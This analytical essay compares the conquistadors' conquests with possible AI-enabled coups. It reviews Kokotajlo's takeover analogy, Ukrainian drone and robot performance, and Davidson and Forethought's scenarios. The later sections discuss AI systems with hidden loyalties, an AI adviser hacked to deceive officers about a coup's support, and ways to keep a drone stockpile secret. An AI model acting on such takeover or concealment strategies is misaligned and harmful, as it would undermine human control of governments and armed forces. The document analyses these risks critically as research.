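Manco rebelled in 1536, and his forces destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Yet he could not retake the capital, Cuzco, where fewer than 200 Spaniards and their Indigenous allies survived a siege of about ten months. The siege is better evidence than Cajamarca of what Spanish weapons could do, because the Incas were now armed, had chosen the moment and knew whom they were fighting. The last independent Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

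### Separating weapons from allies and disease

Guns probably mattered less than horses and steel. A harquebus took about a minute and a half to reload, and Pizarro had only 12. At Otumba, a week after fleeing Tenochtitlan, Cortés had no cannons, but his horsemen reached and killed the Aztec commander. Steel did not make the Spaniards invulnerable. Their opponents' obsidian blades were sharper, though fragile, and many Spaniards swapped their armour for the quilted cotton that local soldiers wore.

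Cannons became more useful in 1521, when Cortés attacked the island city of Tenochtitlan with 13 armed sailing boats. The boats gave the besiegers control of the surrounding lake. Even this advantage depended on allies, because thousands of Tlaxcalan porters had carried the boats' timber over the mountains.

Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520, after the Spaniards had fled. It killed Moctezuma's successor and the Tlaxcalan ruler who had favoured the alliance with the Spaniards. According to QOSHE's *The Aztec empire's collapse shows why ruling through coercion and force fails* (2026), it probably also killed the king of the neighbouring Tarascans, around the time Aztec envoys came to ask for help against the Spaniards. Most Spaniards had some immunity, so the epidemic weakened both Indigenous sides and left the Spaniards relatively stronger.

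In Peru, an epidemic killed the emperor Huayna Capac in the late 1520s, before the conquest, and his sons Huáscar and Atahualpa then fought over the succession. The effects of disease and civil war are hard to separate because the epidemic helped cause the war.

Many historians now object to the idea that a handful of Spaniards conquered whole empires. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, calls it a "misleading question" to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, shows that Black and Indigenous fighters vastly outnumbered the conquistadors and that Indigenous people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards were secondary. He accepts that weapons mattered but rejects the version "whereby weaponry explains everything" (quoted in SuperSummary). The archaeologist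 David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Spaniards could not have conquered the Aztecs without Indigenous allies, who also supplied food, a refuge and knowledge of the country.

The historian Camilla Townsend disagrees about the emphasis. *Burying the White Gods* (2003) puts technology "front and center", including ships, navigation and printing as well as weapons. She argues that scholars have avoided this explanation for fear of implying that Europeans were more intelligent, which does not follow. She finds little evidence that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods. In her view, the Aztecs quickly noticed the gap in technology and responded sensibly.

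Tlaxcala's experience supports part of each view. The Spaniards had nearly been destroyed when they fought without allies, and the Tlaxcalans had been slowly losing to the Aztecs before the Spaniards arrived. Another 250 ordinary warriors would have made almost no difference to Tlaxcala in 1519, but 250 Spaniards helped change the course of the war. Their weapons made the Tlaxcalan army much more effective but did not come close to replacing it.

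### Kokotajlo's case for small advantages

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used these men's conquests to challenge an argument from colleagues that an AI, or anyone else, would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. He replied that the conquistadors began with a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and fought among themselves, but still won. Their technology and their "diplomatic and strategic cunning" were better than their opponents', but in his view not much better.

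His third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand men. Albuquerque had no epidemic or Inca-style civil war to help him, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo doubts that technology was the whole explanation. He thinks that if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would probably not have conquered Mexico, despite knowing it far better than the Spaniards did. He suggests they would have lacked the Spaniards' experience of invading unfamiliar societies. Kokotajlo reports in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs.

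The thought experiment is hard to assess because 500 local warriors would have differed from the Spaniards in ways unrelated to weapons. They would already have belonged to one side in the region's quarrels, whereas the Spaniards, as foreigners, could offer themselves to any side. The local warriors also could not have claimed to represent a powerful king overseas who might send more men.

Experience also explains less of the alliance with Tlaxcala than Kokotajlo implies. According to HistoryNet, Cortés misjudged both his allies and his opponents, and started the fight by sending horsemen to capture a small Tlaxcalan party. Only the Tlaxcalans could end it. Restall considers Cortés "an ordinary man of ordinary abilities", according to The New York Review of Books. Kokotajlo could accept that, since his argument is about what the conquistadors had learned rather than their talent.

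### The replies about disease and technology

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, replied that the main cause was disease, which eventually killed perhaps 90% or more of the Indigenous population. He pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs and Incas. Unlike them, Africans had immunity to Old World diseases.

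Kokotajlo answered that a 90% loss would change the conclusion by only a factor of ten. The cases would then show that a small force can take over a region 1,000 times its size in a period of chaos, rather than one 10,000 times its size. Barnett thought this badly underestimated the damage, because a society that loses nine people in ten also loses its chain of command, so its ability to resist falls by much more than 90%.

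The 90% figure describes the toll of repeated epidemics over many decades, and Kokotajlo suggested that about half the population had died by the time of the conquests. He also stressed, correctly, that Cortés controlled Moctezuma for months before smallpox arrived. But Cortés had lost the city again, along with most of his men, before the disease reached it, so the order of events doesn't show whether he would have won without it. After reading a long history by William Prescott, Kokotajlo put the chance that he would have at more than 10% and possibly more than 50%. Prescott wrote in the nineteenth century, and he told the kind of story about brave, advanced Europeans that Dyck says newer historians are trying to leave behind. Kokotajlo later reported that he had read three histories of the conquests and still held his original view.

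The size of the technological advantage is also in dispute. One reader quoted the military historian Bret Devereaux, who thinks Indigenous military technology was "thousands of years behind" that of Old World farming societies, so that even a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages. Devereaux also considers Portuguese warships practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean. If he is right, the conquests show what a large lead in a few important technologies can do, and they are poor evidence for what a small lead can do. The ports Albuquerque took were also a smaller prize than an empire, and his ships, which were his best weapon, could reach them.

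Kokotajlo chose his cases because they succeeded, though he argued that the conquistadors did not have many failures. When asked, he guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved. Pedro de Alvarado, a veteran of the conquest of Mexico, also failed when he tried to seize the northern Inca lands in 1534. He lost many people in the snow of the Andes and found that rival Spaniards had got there first. The Maya had no single emperor to capture, and their last independent kingdom survived until 1697.

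Another problem with the ratio of 1 to 10,000 is that it compares only the conquerors with the society they attacked, and leaves out the allies who made up most of their side. Kokotajlo made allies central to his theory. In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory attracts allies who help to win the next one, and he estimated that 98% of Cortés's army was Indigenous. His theory is close to Singh's account of coups, in which soldiers back the side they expect others to back, and it is a good answer to the claim that a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else combined.

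### What would be different in a modern state

A force with better weapons could win a first battle today, and people who saw it win might join it. But Tlaxcala had its own government and army, and had been fighting the Aztecs long before the Spaniards came. Most modern states contain nothing comparable. An attacker would have to find allies among army officers, regional forces or foreign governments, and would find few in a country whose army stayed united. Kokotajlo himself suggests picturing a conflict between humans and other humans with AI advisers, rather than between humans and robots.

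The Spaniards also benefited from their opponents' ignorance. Pizarro could use a trick much like the one Cortés had used 13 years earlier because no warning had reached Peru from Mexico. Their opponents still adapted quickly. The Tlaxcalans attacked at night after a few days of fighting, and Dyck notes that the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. The Incas lacked the industry to equip a whole army that way, but many modern states have it. A modern army can also study foreign wars, examine captured equipment and buy or build similar weapons.

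But adapting takes time, and the capture of Atahualpa took only an afternoon. A weapon that an army had never seen could therefore decide a coup, especially if the attackers had developed it in secret. The army's ability to copy the weapon would matter only if the government, or someone entitled to replace it, survived the first few days. Atahualpa's subjects kept obeying him after his capture, but in Haiti and Venezuela someone else took over from the president within days. The Aztecs also chose a new emperor once they had turned against the Spaniards.

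Potential allies might also misjudge what they were joining. Carballo explains that powers in central Mexico usually taxed the peoples they defeated and otherwise left them alone, so the Tlaxcalans had little reason to expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel Maya helped the Spaniards against neighbouring peoples and later rebelled against the Spaniards, but by then the neighbours who might have helped the revolt had already been defeated.

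## Which of a soldier's tasks autonomous weapons can do

Spanish guns, horses and steel were good at breaking an enemy's line, but Cortés relied on allies for most of an army's other tasks. Modern drones and robots are also much better at some military tasks than others. A force seizing a government has to threaten and detain people, attack those who resist, guard places and control crowds. It also has to show observers that part of the army has changed sides. If Singh is right about coups, showing this can matter more than the other tasks because it changes what undecided officers expect.

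Most of the recent evidence comes from Ukraine, where both armies use drones in large numbers. This evidence is strongest on attacks in open country and weakest on dealing with crowds, since few civilians remain near the front.

### From remote control to independent target selection

People often call drones autonomous, but many of them have a human pilot throughout the flight. It helps to separate five degrees of autonomy:

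| Degree | What the machine does by itself | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Keeps itself stable | Steers, chooses the target and attacks |
| Automated movement | Follows a route | Chooses the target and attacks |
| Automated final approach | Follows a target to the point of impact | Chooses the target and orders the attack |
| Supervised target selection | Finds and attacks targets | Watches, and can stop an attack |
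| Independent target selection | Finds and attacks targets | Activates the machine |

Machines in the last two rows are autonomous weapons, because they can attack without further human action.

For someone planning a takeover, the main difference between remotely controlled and autonomous weapons is how many people have to cooperate. A hundred remotely controlled drones need pilots who are willing to attack their own country's soldiers or officials, and any of those pilots could refuse or reveal the plan. If the drones chose their own targets, the commander might need only a few technicians. But the drones would then have to tell friends from enemies, which is harder in a coup than in most wars because both sides wear the same uniform.

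Recent progress in ground robots has mostly been in movement. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a robot that covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering. Troops had mapped the route beforehand, and the crew watched for mines and Russian drones. In *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026), another manufacturer says that AI drove its robots along a front-line route for 17 hours. Neither drive required a robot to choose a target.

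Aerial drones are more advanced. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, writes that both sides increasingly use fully autonomous ones. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's more detailed study for the Australian Army, describes automatic guidance in the last part of the flight, which is much less autonomous. It is hard to tell from published reports how many drones choose their own targets.

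### How many capable machines exist

In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Most are small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Molloy puts FPV production at 4.5 million in 2025. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* gives a Ukrainian estimate of 8 to 9 million for 2026.

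Deliveries to the army have grown even faster. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the defence ministry's procurement agency received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. The agency may be buying a larger share of what the factories make.

Ground robots are far scarcer. Noone's estimate of Ukraine's fleet in September 2026 was several thousand. Zelensky has asked manufacturers for at least 50,000, according to ForUA's *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами*.

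Humanoid robots are even rarer in war. Market researchers estimated that companies shipped roughly 13,000 to 18,000 of them worldwide in 2025, and production has probably grown since. Noone reports that Ukraine's army considers them heavy, expensive and prone to falling over. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the British think tank RUSI, told Noone that four-legged robots were much more likely to reach the front soon.

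Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) give a much larger total in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND. They count self-driving vehicles, drones and mobile robots together and find that these far outnumber the American government's civilian and military workforce. This compares the whole world's robots with one country's government employees, and most of the robots could do very little of a soldier's work. A self-driving car, for example, can block a road but can't search a building.

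Vermeer and colleagues worry mainly about a future in which a very capable AI, or people using one, could take control of robots that others had bought. A small group would then not need to build its own army. Vermeer and colleagues see the greatest danger in robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and powerful onboard computers. No one seems to have published a count of robots that can do most of a soldier's tasks, and such robots may not exist yet.

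### How often they work

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months on a Ukrainian FPV drone team in 2024 and 2025 and recorded its results. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay 2025) reports that 43% of sorties hit the intended target and that Russian jamming defeated 31%. About a quarter of the drones had faults that stopped them from taking off, so 100 drones delivered to the team would have produced about 32 hits.

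Other estimates are similar or lower:

| Drones | Share that hit or reached the target |
|---|---|
| Jajcay's team, sorties flown | 43% |
| Jajcay's team, including missions it had to decline | 20% to 30% |
| Ukrainian FPV drones in 2024, according to RUSI | 20% to 40% |
| Ukrainian long-range drones against well-defended sites | About 10% |

The third row comes from RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*. The last row comes from a later RUSI study, which Militarnyi describes in *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Both sides have changed their equipment since 2024, so the FPV rates may be out of date.

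Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said in July 2026 that drones had hit more than 800,000 targets that year (Karal, 2026, *Ukrayna'nın umudu İHA'lar*). At 10 million drones a year, factories would have made about 5.5 million by then, or roughly seven for every target hit. This ratio is crude because some drones were still in storage and others can attack many times. The government also has reason to publish impressive numbers.

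Air defences can be very effective where a government concentrates them. According to Euromaidan Press (2025), Russia shoots down the vast majority of long-range drones near its most important sites, but it has too many sites to protect them all. A capital's government district is small, so it is easier to protect than a country's oil refineries. But many capitals have few defences against drones in peacetime. In September 2025, Copenhagen's airport closed for about four hours after sightings of a few unidentified drones.

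Ground robots also suffer heavy losses. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ones in 2026 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). Yet the Ukrainian General Staff's total for the whole war was only 3,213 in late November. The two totals probably use different counting rules. One may, for example, include damaged robots while the other includes only destroyed ones.

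### The tasks compared

| Task | Aerial drones | Ground robots | Humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten people | Yes | Yes | Unproven |
| Attack | Yes, on a huge scale | Yes, but rarely so far | Unproven |
| Guard a place | Partly: can watch and strike | Partly, with regular human support | Unproven |
| Detain people | Can induce surrender | Can induce surrender | Unproven |
| Control a crowd | Can disperse or harm it | Little evidence | Unproven |
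| Show that part of the army has changed sides | Only if soldiers are known to operate them | Same | Same |

**Attacking and threatening.** Aerial drones are best at attacking. Molloy attributes about 80% of battlefield casualties in Ukraine to them. Ground robots can also attack but seldom do. They carried out 111,377 missions in the first eight months of 2026, mostly to deliver supplies or evacuate the wounded, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. It reports that Ukrainian soldiers had carried out only "dozens" of robotic assaults. If that means fewer than 100, assaults were less than one mission in a thousand.

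*Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) describes a larger attempt, in which 28 armed ground robots attacked Russian positions and lost to Russian aerial drones. Axe thinks a later attack of this kind might get through. The account of this attack comes from Russian sources (Defense Express, *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*), so the details are uncertain.

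Robots cannot clear a building or a trench as infantry can, according to *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. This weakness is more serious in a coup than at the front, because the targets of a coup are buildings such as palaces, ministries and television stations. A drone may be able to destroy a television studio, but plotters who want to broadcast from it need people inside.

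**Guarding.** Machines already help to hold ground. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in some sectors of the Ukrainian front, at most 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometres, or about one or two soldiers per kilometre. This figure excludes the drone crews, gunners and mechanics who support them from further back. One Ukrainian commander said that an armed ground robot had held a position for about 45 days, but its crew had to service and reload it about every two days.

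A machine gun on tracks might defend a trench by keeping everyone out, but new rulers guarding a ministry need the civil servants to come in and work. Someone has to check who is entering, settle disputes at the door and decide what to do about a person who ignores a warning.

**Detaining.** At least two Russian soldiers have surrendered to the robots of one Ukrainian unit, according to The Jerusalem Post, so people can find a machine's threat credible. But someone still has to search the prisoners, lock them up and feed them. This limits how much drones could help capture a leader, because they can't hold anyone prisoner. A drone might kill a president instead, but in Haiti killing the president did not give the attackers control of the state.

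**Controlling crowds.** Police have dropped tear gas from drones, for instance on Indian farmers in February 2024, while officers on the ground did the rest of the crowd control. Dispersing people takes much less judgement than deciding whom to arrest and whom to let through. Autonomous weapons would also lack the reluctance that held back soldiers in Seoul in 2024 and probably in Moscow in 1991. For a ruler willing to kill protesters, this may be the weapons' greatest advantage over troops. The killings could still turn officials and forces that had not taken sides against the ruler, as the shooting of protesters helped to do in Madagascar.

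**Showing that the army has split.** When a battalion joins a coup, other officers learn that its commander and several hundred soldiers have sided with the plotters. If 500 autonomous drones appear over the capital, officers learn only that someone controls 500 drones. They may conclude that the plotters are strong, and some may give in. But they have no new evidence that their fellow officers want the coup or will accept it, and they may even suspect a foreign attack. Remotely controlled drones could be clearer evidence of a split if everyone knew that a regular army unit was flying them, because its soldiers would have chosen to take part.

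### How many people the machines need

Ukraine's growing use of ground robots has depended on people as well as production. According to InternetUA's *50 тисяч місій за пів року* (2026), the number of units using them rose from 117 in January 2026 to 230 in May, and monthly missions rose from 7,511 to 14,059. Missions per unit fell slightly, from about 64 to 61, so the growth came from equipping more units.

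Better automation could let one person supervise ten robots instead of steering one, so the same crews could in principle do far more. But people would still have to repair, load and recover the machines. Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, whose corps is among Ukraine's most advanced users of ground robots, told Reuters that he wanted to replace about a third of its frontline troops with robots by the end of 2026. Even if he succeeds, about two-thirds of those troops will remain, along with everyone who operates the robots.

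### The strike on Russian air bases, June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with 117 drones it had smuggled into Russia and launched there. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed. Even on the lower estimate, Russia lost bombers that it no longer manufactures, and the drones cost very little by comparison.

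The attack is the best recent example of large-scale surprise. Russia had strong air defences and had been at war for more than three years, yet it did not detect the plan in time. A group that achieved similar surprise against a government in peacetime might have a higher hit rate than forces at the front.

But the 117 drones required far more than a handful of people. Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot and that preparations had taken more than a year and a half. The planners also had the support of a national intelligence service. In the earlier model of secrecy, a plan known to 117 people, each with a 1% chance of revealing it, would have only a 31% chance of staying secret. The pilots may have learned the details late, which would have improved the odds of secrecy, but drivers, technicians and intelligence officers could also have exposed the operation.

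The task also suited drones unusually well. Parked bombers are valuable, fragile and unable to move without a crew, and Ukraine needed only to damage them. It did not have to occupy the bases or persuade anyone in Russia to obey new orders. All the bases stayed under Russian control, and Russia continued the war. Surprise will probably be harder to achieve again, since other governments have studied the attack.

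### Do cheap drones favour small groups?

People who think drones weaken states point out that a group that could never afford an air force can buy precise weapons for a few hundred dollars each. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) summarises and then criticises their view that if cheap drones make military power available to almost anyone, the link between wealth and power may weaken and many small groups could fight large wars. Armed drones have spread. Molloy counts three countries that had them in 2010, more than 40 in 2024 and 118 today, though the last jump is so steep that the counts may use different definitions.

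Calcara and colleagues replied that drones are vulnerable to air defences and jamming, and that they depend on skilled people and expensive support. They based this on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. Their study is now mainly of historical interest, because it covered drones weighing more than 600 kilograms and came before Ukraine began using small ones by the million. Their point about skilled people and support still fits the newer evidence better than their doubts about what drones can do in battle.

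More recent sceptics often address what a rich army should buy rather than what a small group could use. Justin Bronk of RUSI warns Western armed forces not to rely heavily on drones, according to Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles*. Jajcay argues that mortars and artillery are usually cheaper and more reliable. Both could be right about rich armies, but a small group has no artillery to fall back on, so a weapon that hits its target a third of the time may be a huge improvement for it.

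The main example on the other side, Ukraine, has a similar problem. Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, but it is not a small group. According to Molloy, more than 500 companies made its FPV drones in 2025, and foreign governments pay for part of the production. Ukraine's experience shows what drones can do for a state with factories and training schools, so it is only indirect evidence of what a few hundred conspirators could do.

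Two cases from other countries are more relevant. In Syria, rebels used drones in the offensive that overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in less than two weeks in late 2024. They also had thousands of fighters on the ground, and much of Assad's army stopped fighting, so it is hard to tell how much the drones contributed. In Haiti, government forces have used explosive drones since March 2025 against the gangs that control most of the capital. The drones killed hundreds of people in the first year, including children, but the gangs still held most of the city at the end of 2025. The government did not have enough police and soldiers to move into the areas it attacked.

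Ukraine is short of soldiers too, despite its millions of drones. Livingstone reports that many frontline units have only 50% to 60% of the soldiers they are supposed to have, and that analysts put the army's overall shortfall at 300,000.

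## The claim that 10,000 drones could be enough

Whether the war in Ukraine or the 1980 coup in Liberia is the closer comparison depends on what Davidson and others claimed. At its 2026 rate of production, Ukraine makes 10,000 drones in less than nine hours, yet it has not defeated Russia. By that standard, 10,000 drones could hardly overthrow the government of a large country. In Liberia, 17 soldiers, or not many more, overthrew the government.

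### The claims and their conditions

Davidson gave the figure of 10,000 in an April 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked how small a set of robots could "currently" stage a coup, and whether to picture millions of drones. Davidson replied that it could be "maybe as few as just 10,000 drones", which would seize key targets and intimidate key people.

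He attached two conditions. Something would have to keep the existing armed forces from acting, so that the drones would not have to defeat them. The AI behind the drones would also have to be very good at political strategy, so that it could build alliances and look more powerful than it was.

The two men were discussing a future in which one company's AI designs new weapons and runs factories without human workers, despite the word "currently". Davidson mostly had the United States in mind. His figure of 10,000 is an informal guess at a lower limit. He gave no calculation that others could check, and a few minutes earlier Wiblin had pictured tens of millions of drones in the same scenario.

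*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a longer report by Davidson and two co-authors for the Oxford research organisation Forethought, measures force in soldiers. They argue that coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" where the plotters could prevent others from intervening. Three to five battalions would be about 900 to 5,000 soldiers, but their examples are far smaller: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and 10 in Ghana in 1981. Gabon is a poor example because French troops restored the president within days, so the coup fails Powell and Thyne's seven-day test. It also took place in 1964, not in 1963 as they write. The other two coups succeeded, but in countries where soldiers had already overthrown several governments.

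In another interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said it would be enough for a coup if 10% of AI systems were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. He had just argued that someone with a tenth of an army could similarly take power if the remaining soldiers each believed that most of the others supported the new leader.

*Near-Term Risk*, a 2013 discussion on the forum LessWrong, considered a much larger force. It followed a talk by the novelist Daniel Suarez, who warned that autonomous weapons would let a few people concentrate power. One participant asked how long the American government would need to build 100 million killer robots. Another answered that it never would, because maintenance at $6,000 per robot would use up the whole military budget, and the true cost was probably about a thousand times higher.

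The sceptic was thinking of large aircraft such as the Predator. Small drones now cost a few hundred dollars each, so the objection is much weaker today, and a large company could easily afford 10,000 of them. The two figures are also for different scenarios. The participant who asked about 100 million robots was imagining an army that could kill every American, while Davidson was imagining one that few people would fight.

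Another objection in *Near-Term Risk* has held up better. Even a weapon that decides for itself when to fire needs people to fuel it, arm it and put it in the right place. Participants cited a figure of about 168 people to keep one Predator in the air for 24 hours. Small drones need far fewer, but Ukraine's ground robots still need crews to service and reload them.

Newer discussions focus on how many drones one person can direct. DroneXL (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could let one person control a large network of armed drones. It adds that the Chinese military demonstrated one operator controlling 200 drones in early 2026. Vision of Humanity, which publishes the Global Peace Index, also mentions a demonstration with more than 200. At 200 drones per operator, 50 people could direct 10,000. Neither source estimates how many drones a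 takeover would need.

### How 10,000 drones compare with 10,000 soldiers

A force of 10,000 soldiers would be larger than any that seized power in Togo, Seychelles, the Comoros, Grenada, Liberia or Suriname. But Turkey's failed coup of 2016 had 8,651 participants, only slightly fewer, so a human force of 10,000 would not be guaranteed to succeed either.

Most small drones can attack only once, and many fail. At the rate Jajcay recorded in his Ukrainian unit, 10,000 delivered drones would produce about 3,200 hits. Choussat (2026) writes that 75% of some types never reach their targets; at that rate, 2,500 of the 10,000 would. He expects greater autonomy to overcome these limits soon. A force that surprised a capital in peacetime might also do better than one attacking prepared troops.

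Davidson's claim assumes that the drones can seize targets as well as intimidate people. Even with a higher hit rate, today's aerial drones would be suited to intimidation but not to seizing the inside of buildings. Unless much better ground robots became available, the attackers would need people to do that, perhaps a few hundred, which is already the size of many human coups. The drones would then be supporting a conventional seizing force, and the plotters would again have to recruit people who might reveal the plot.

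### Fewer recruits, but a stockpile to hide

Replacing people with machines could make a plot much easier to keep secret. If each of 10,000 drones had its own pilot, and each pilot had a 0.1% chance of revealing the plan, the chance that nobody did would be about 1 in 22,000. If 50 operators ran all the drones, the plan would have a 61% chance of staying secret, even if each operator had a 1% chance of revealing it. If another 200 technicians, drivers and guards knew the plan and were equally likely to reveal it, that chance would fall to 8%. The advantage therefore depends on automating the support work as well as the flying.

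Soldiers who plot a coup normally have weapons already, but a private group would have to make or buy its drones and store them. Suppose the government has a 5% chance each month of discovering the stockpile. The stockpile would then have a 54% chance of staying hidden for a year and a 16% chance of staying hidden for three years. The 5% is invented, but the longer the group needs, the worse its chances become, even if no member talks. Ukraine needed more than a year and a half to prepare its attack on Russian air bases with 117 drones, and Davidson's 10,000 is about 85 times as many.

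Forethought accepts that today people would notice a private army and shut it down long before it could challenge a national one. It argues that AI could make building such an army faster and remove the workers who might report it. Davidson added on 80,000 Hours that a company could describe its machines as general-purpose robots, leaving officials unsure whether they were a military threat.

Suppliers would still be a source of leaks. In August 2026 researchers at the Carnegie Endowment wrote that mass production of autonomous drones would require a massive expansion of manufacturing and alternatives to Chinese components that do not yet exist. They were writing about a major war, and 10,000 drones are only about 0.1% of what Ukraine makes in a year, so the obstacle would be smaller for a coup. But automating its own factory would not be enough to hide a company's purchases of foreign parts.

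None of this applies to machines the army already owns. A head of state who planned to use them would not need to hide a stockpile, and might need to tell very few people.

### What officers would learn from a drone force

Unlike a battalion that joins a coup, a private company's drones would not show commanders that part of their own army had changed sides. If Singh is right about how soldiers choose a side, a private drone force could even unite an army that human plotters might have divided. This inference from Singh's theory is untested, because no army has yet faced a coup by machines.

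In the earlier model of a commander's choice, a commander who dreads fighting other soldiers resists only if they put the coup's chance of success below 12.5%. Shooting down drones does not mean killing comrades, and without that dread the threshold rises to 25%. A commander who gives the coup a 20% chance would therefore stand aside if it were carried out by soldiers but fight if it were carried out by drones.

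Officers might also expect to lose their jobs. Forethought warns that a ruler with sufficiently capable AI could replace even loyal supporters. Like the Krahn soldiers in Liberia, officers who believed this would have good reason to fight however poor the government's chances were.

Fear could also help the attackers. A commander who believed a drone could find him at home might do nothing, and the sudden appearance of a force nobody had known about could make the attackers seem likely to win. The effect would depend on whether officers saw the force as proof of the attackers' strength or as an attack on the army itself.

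Davidson's condition about political strategy is meant to deal with this problem. Depending on whether an AI could persuade every general that the others had already agreed, a few hundred drones might be enough or 10,000 might be far too few. Forethought even describes a coup with no drones, in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser and plotters hack it to tell the officers that the coup has broad support. These scenarios depend mostly on persuasion, so quoting the number of drones without mentioning it is misleading.

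It is hard to say how good AI is at this kind of strategy. On AXRP, Davidson recalled studies in which AI was almost as persuasive as the most persuasive people. But he expected strategic planning to develop later than skills such as coding, because AI gets less clear feedback on whether a political plan was good. Convincing a stranger in an online debate is much easier than convincing a general who can telephone his colleagues. One such call helped to stop the Spanish coup of 1981.

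### Four situations

The number of machines needed depends on who controls them and how the army reacts. Forethought describes several routes to a coup using military AI, including a command structure that gives one leader too much control, hidden loyalties, hacking and a secret build-up of weapons. The table compares four situations based on these routes with the historical record.

| Situation | What the number depends on | Most similar cases |
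|---|---|---|
| A head of state orders military robots to act, and the army waits | How many places they must control, and whether they can do a soldier's work there | Seoul 2024, if the soldiers had fully obeyed |
| Deployed military systems have hidden loyalties | What share of them do, and how the other systems and the soldiers react | Seychelles 1977, where the plotters had won over police officers |
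| A private force attacks, and the army waits | The guards close enough to respond, and who obeys the attackers afterwards | Comoros 1978; the Wagner march of 2023 |
| A private force attacks, and the army fights | How many loyal troops can arrive, and how fast the attackers lose machines | Seychelles 1981; Kinshasa 2024; Cortés against Tlaxcala |

A head of state might need the fewest machines. In Seoul, a few hundred robots that obeyed orders to carry people out of a building might have stopped the lawmakers from voting. Robots that can do this may not exist yet, and using drones that can only kill against the lawmakers would have destroyed President Yoon's claim to be acting lawfully.

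Davidson thinks this route would not require a brilliant AI strategist. On AXRP, he imagined a president arguing openly that military AI should be under the commander-in-chief's control, as weapons always have been. He thinks this would go against the intention of the American constitution but is not confident that the text forbids it. Officers would also find it harder to resist a president than an intruder, because they would have to disobey their lawful superior. A president who won this argument might need far fewer than 10,000 machines on the day of the coup.

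Hidden loyalties would make some of the army's own machines obey an outsider, such as an executive of the company that built their software. Unlike a private drone force, these machines would at first look like army units that had changed sides. Davidson's estimate of 10% is plausible here only because he assumes that the other 90% do nothing. If one in nine of those resisted, the two sides would be equal in number. If half resisted, the secretly loyal systems would be outnumbered 4.5 to 1, and under Lanchester's square law each would have to be about 20 times as effective as an opponent. Human soldiers might resist too.

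Soldiers who stand aside during a coup can change their minds before it ends, but designers could build machines to stay inactive in a crisis, so a government could not count on them for its defence. Hackers might achieve the same result by disabling some machines and taking over others. The closest historical parallel is the capture of the police armoury in Seychelles.

Davidson is unsure whether hidden loyalties would work. Armies will probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems rather than copies of one model, and he told AXRP that keeping them all under one group's secret control might be impossible. Someone might also test a stored copy of the original model years later and expose the plot.

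Davidson's figure of 10,000 drones applies when a private force attacks and the army waits. When the AXRP interviewer asked about coups by mercenaries, Davidson could not think of any, and the interviewer suggested Prigozhin's march on Moscow. Denard's 1978 landing in the Comoros is a better example because it succeeded, but he brought back a former president whom officials could obey. Prigozhin had a far larger force than Denard but lacked support in Moscow. A company's chief executive with 10,000 drones might also lack support in the capital.

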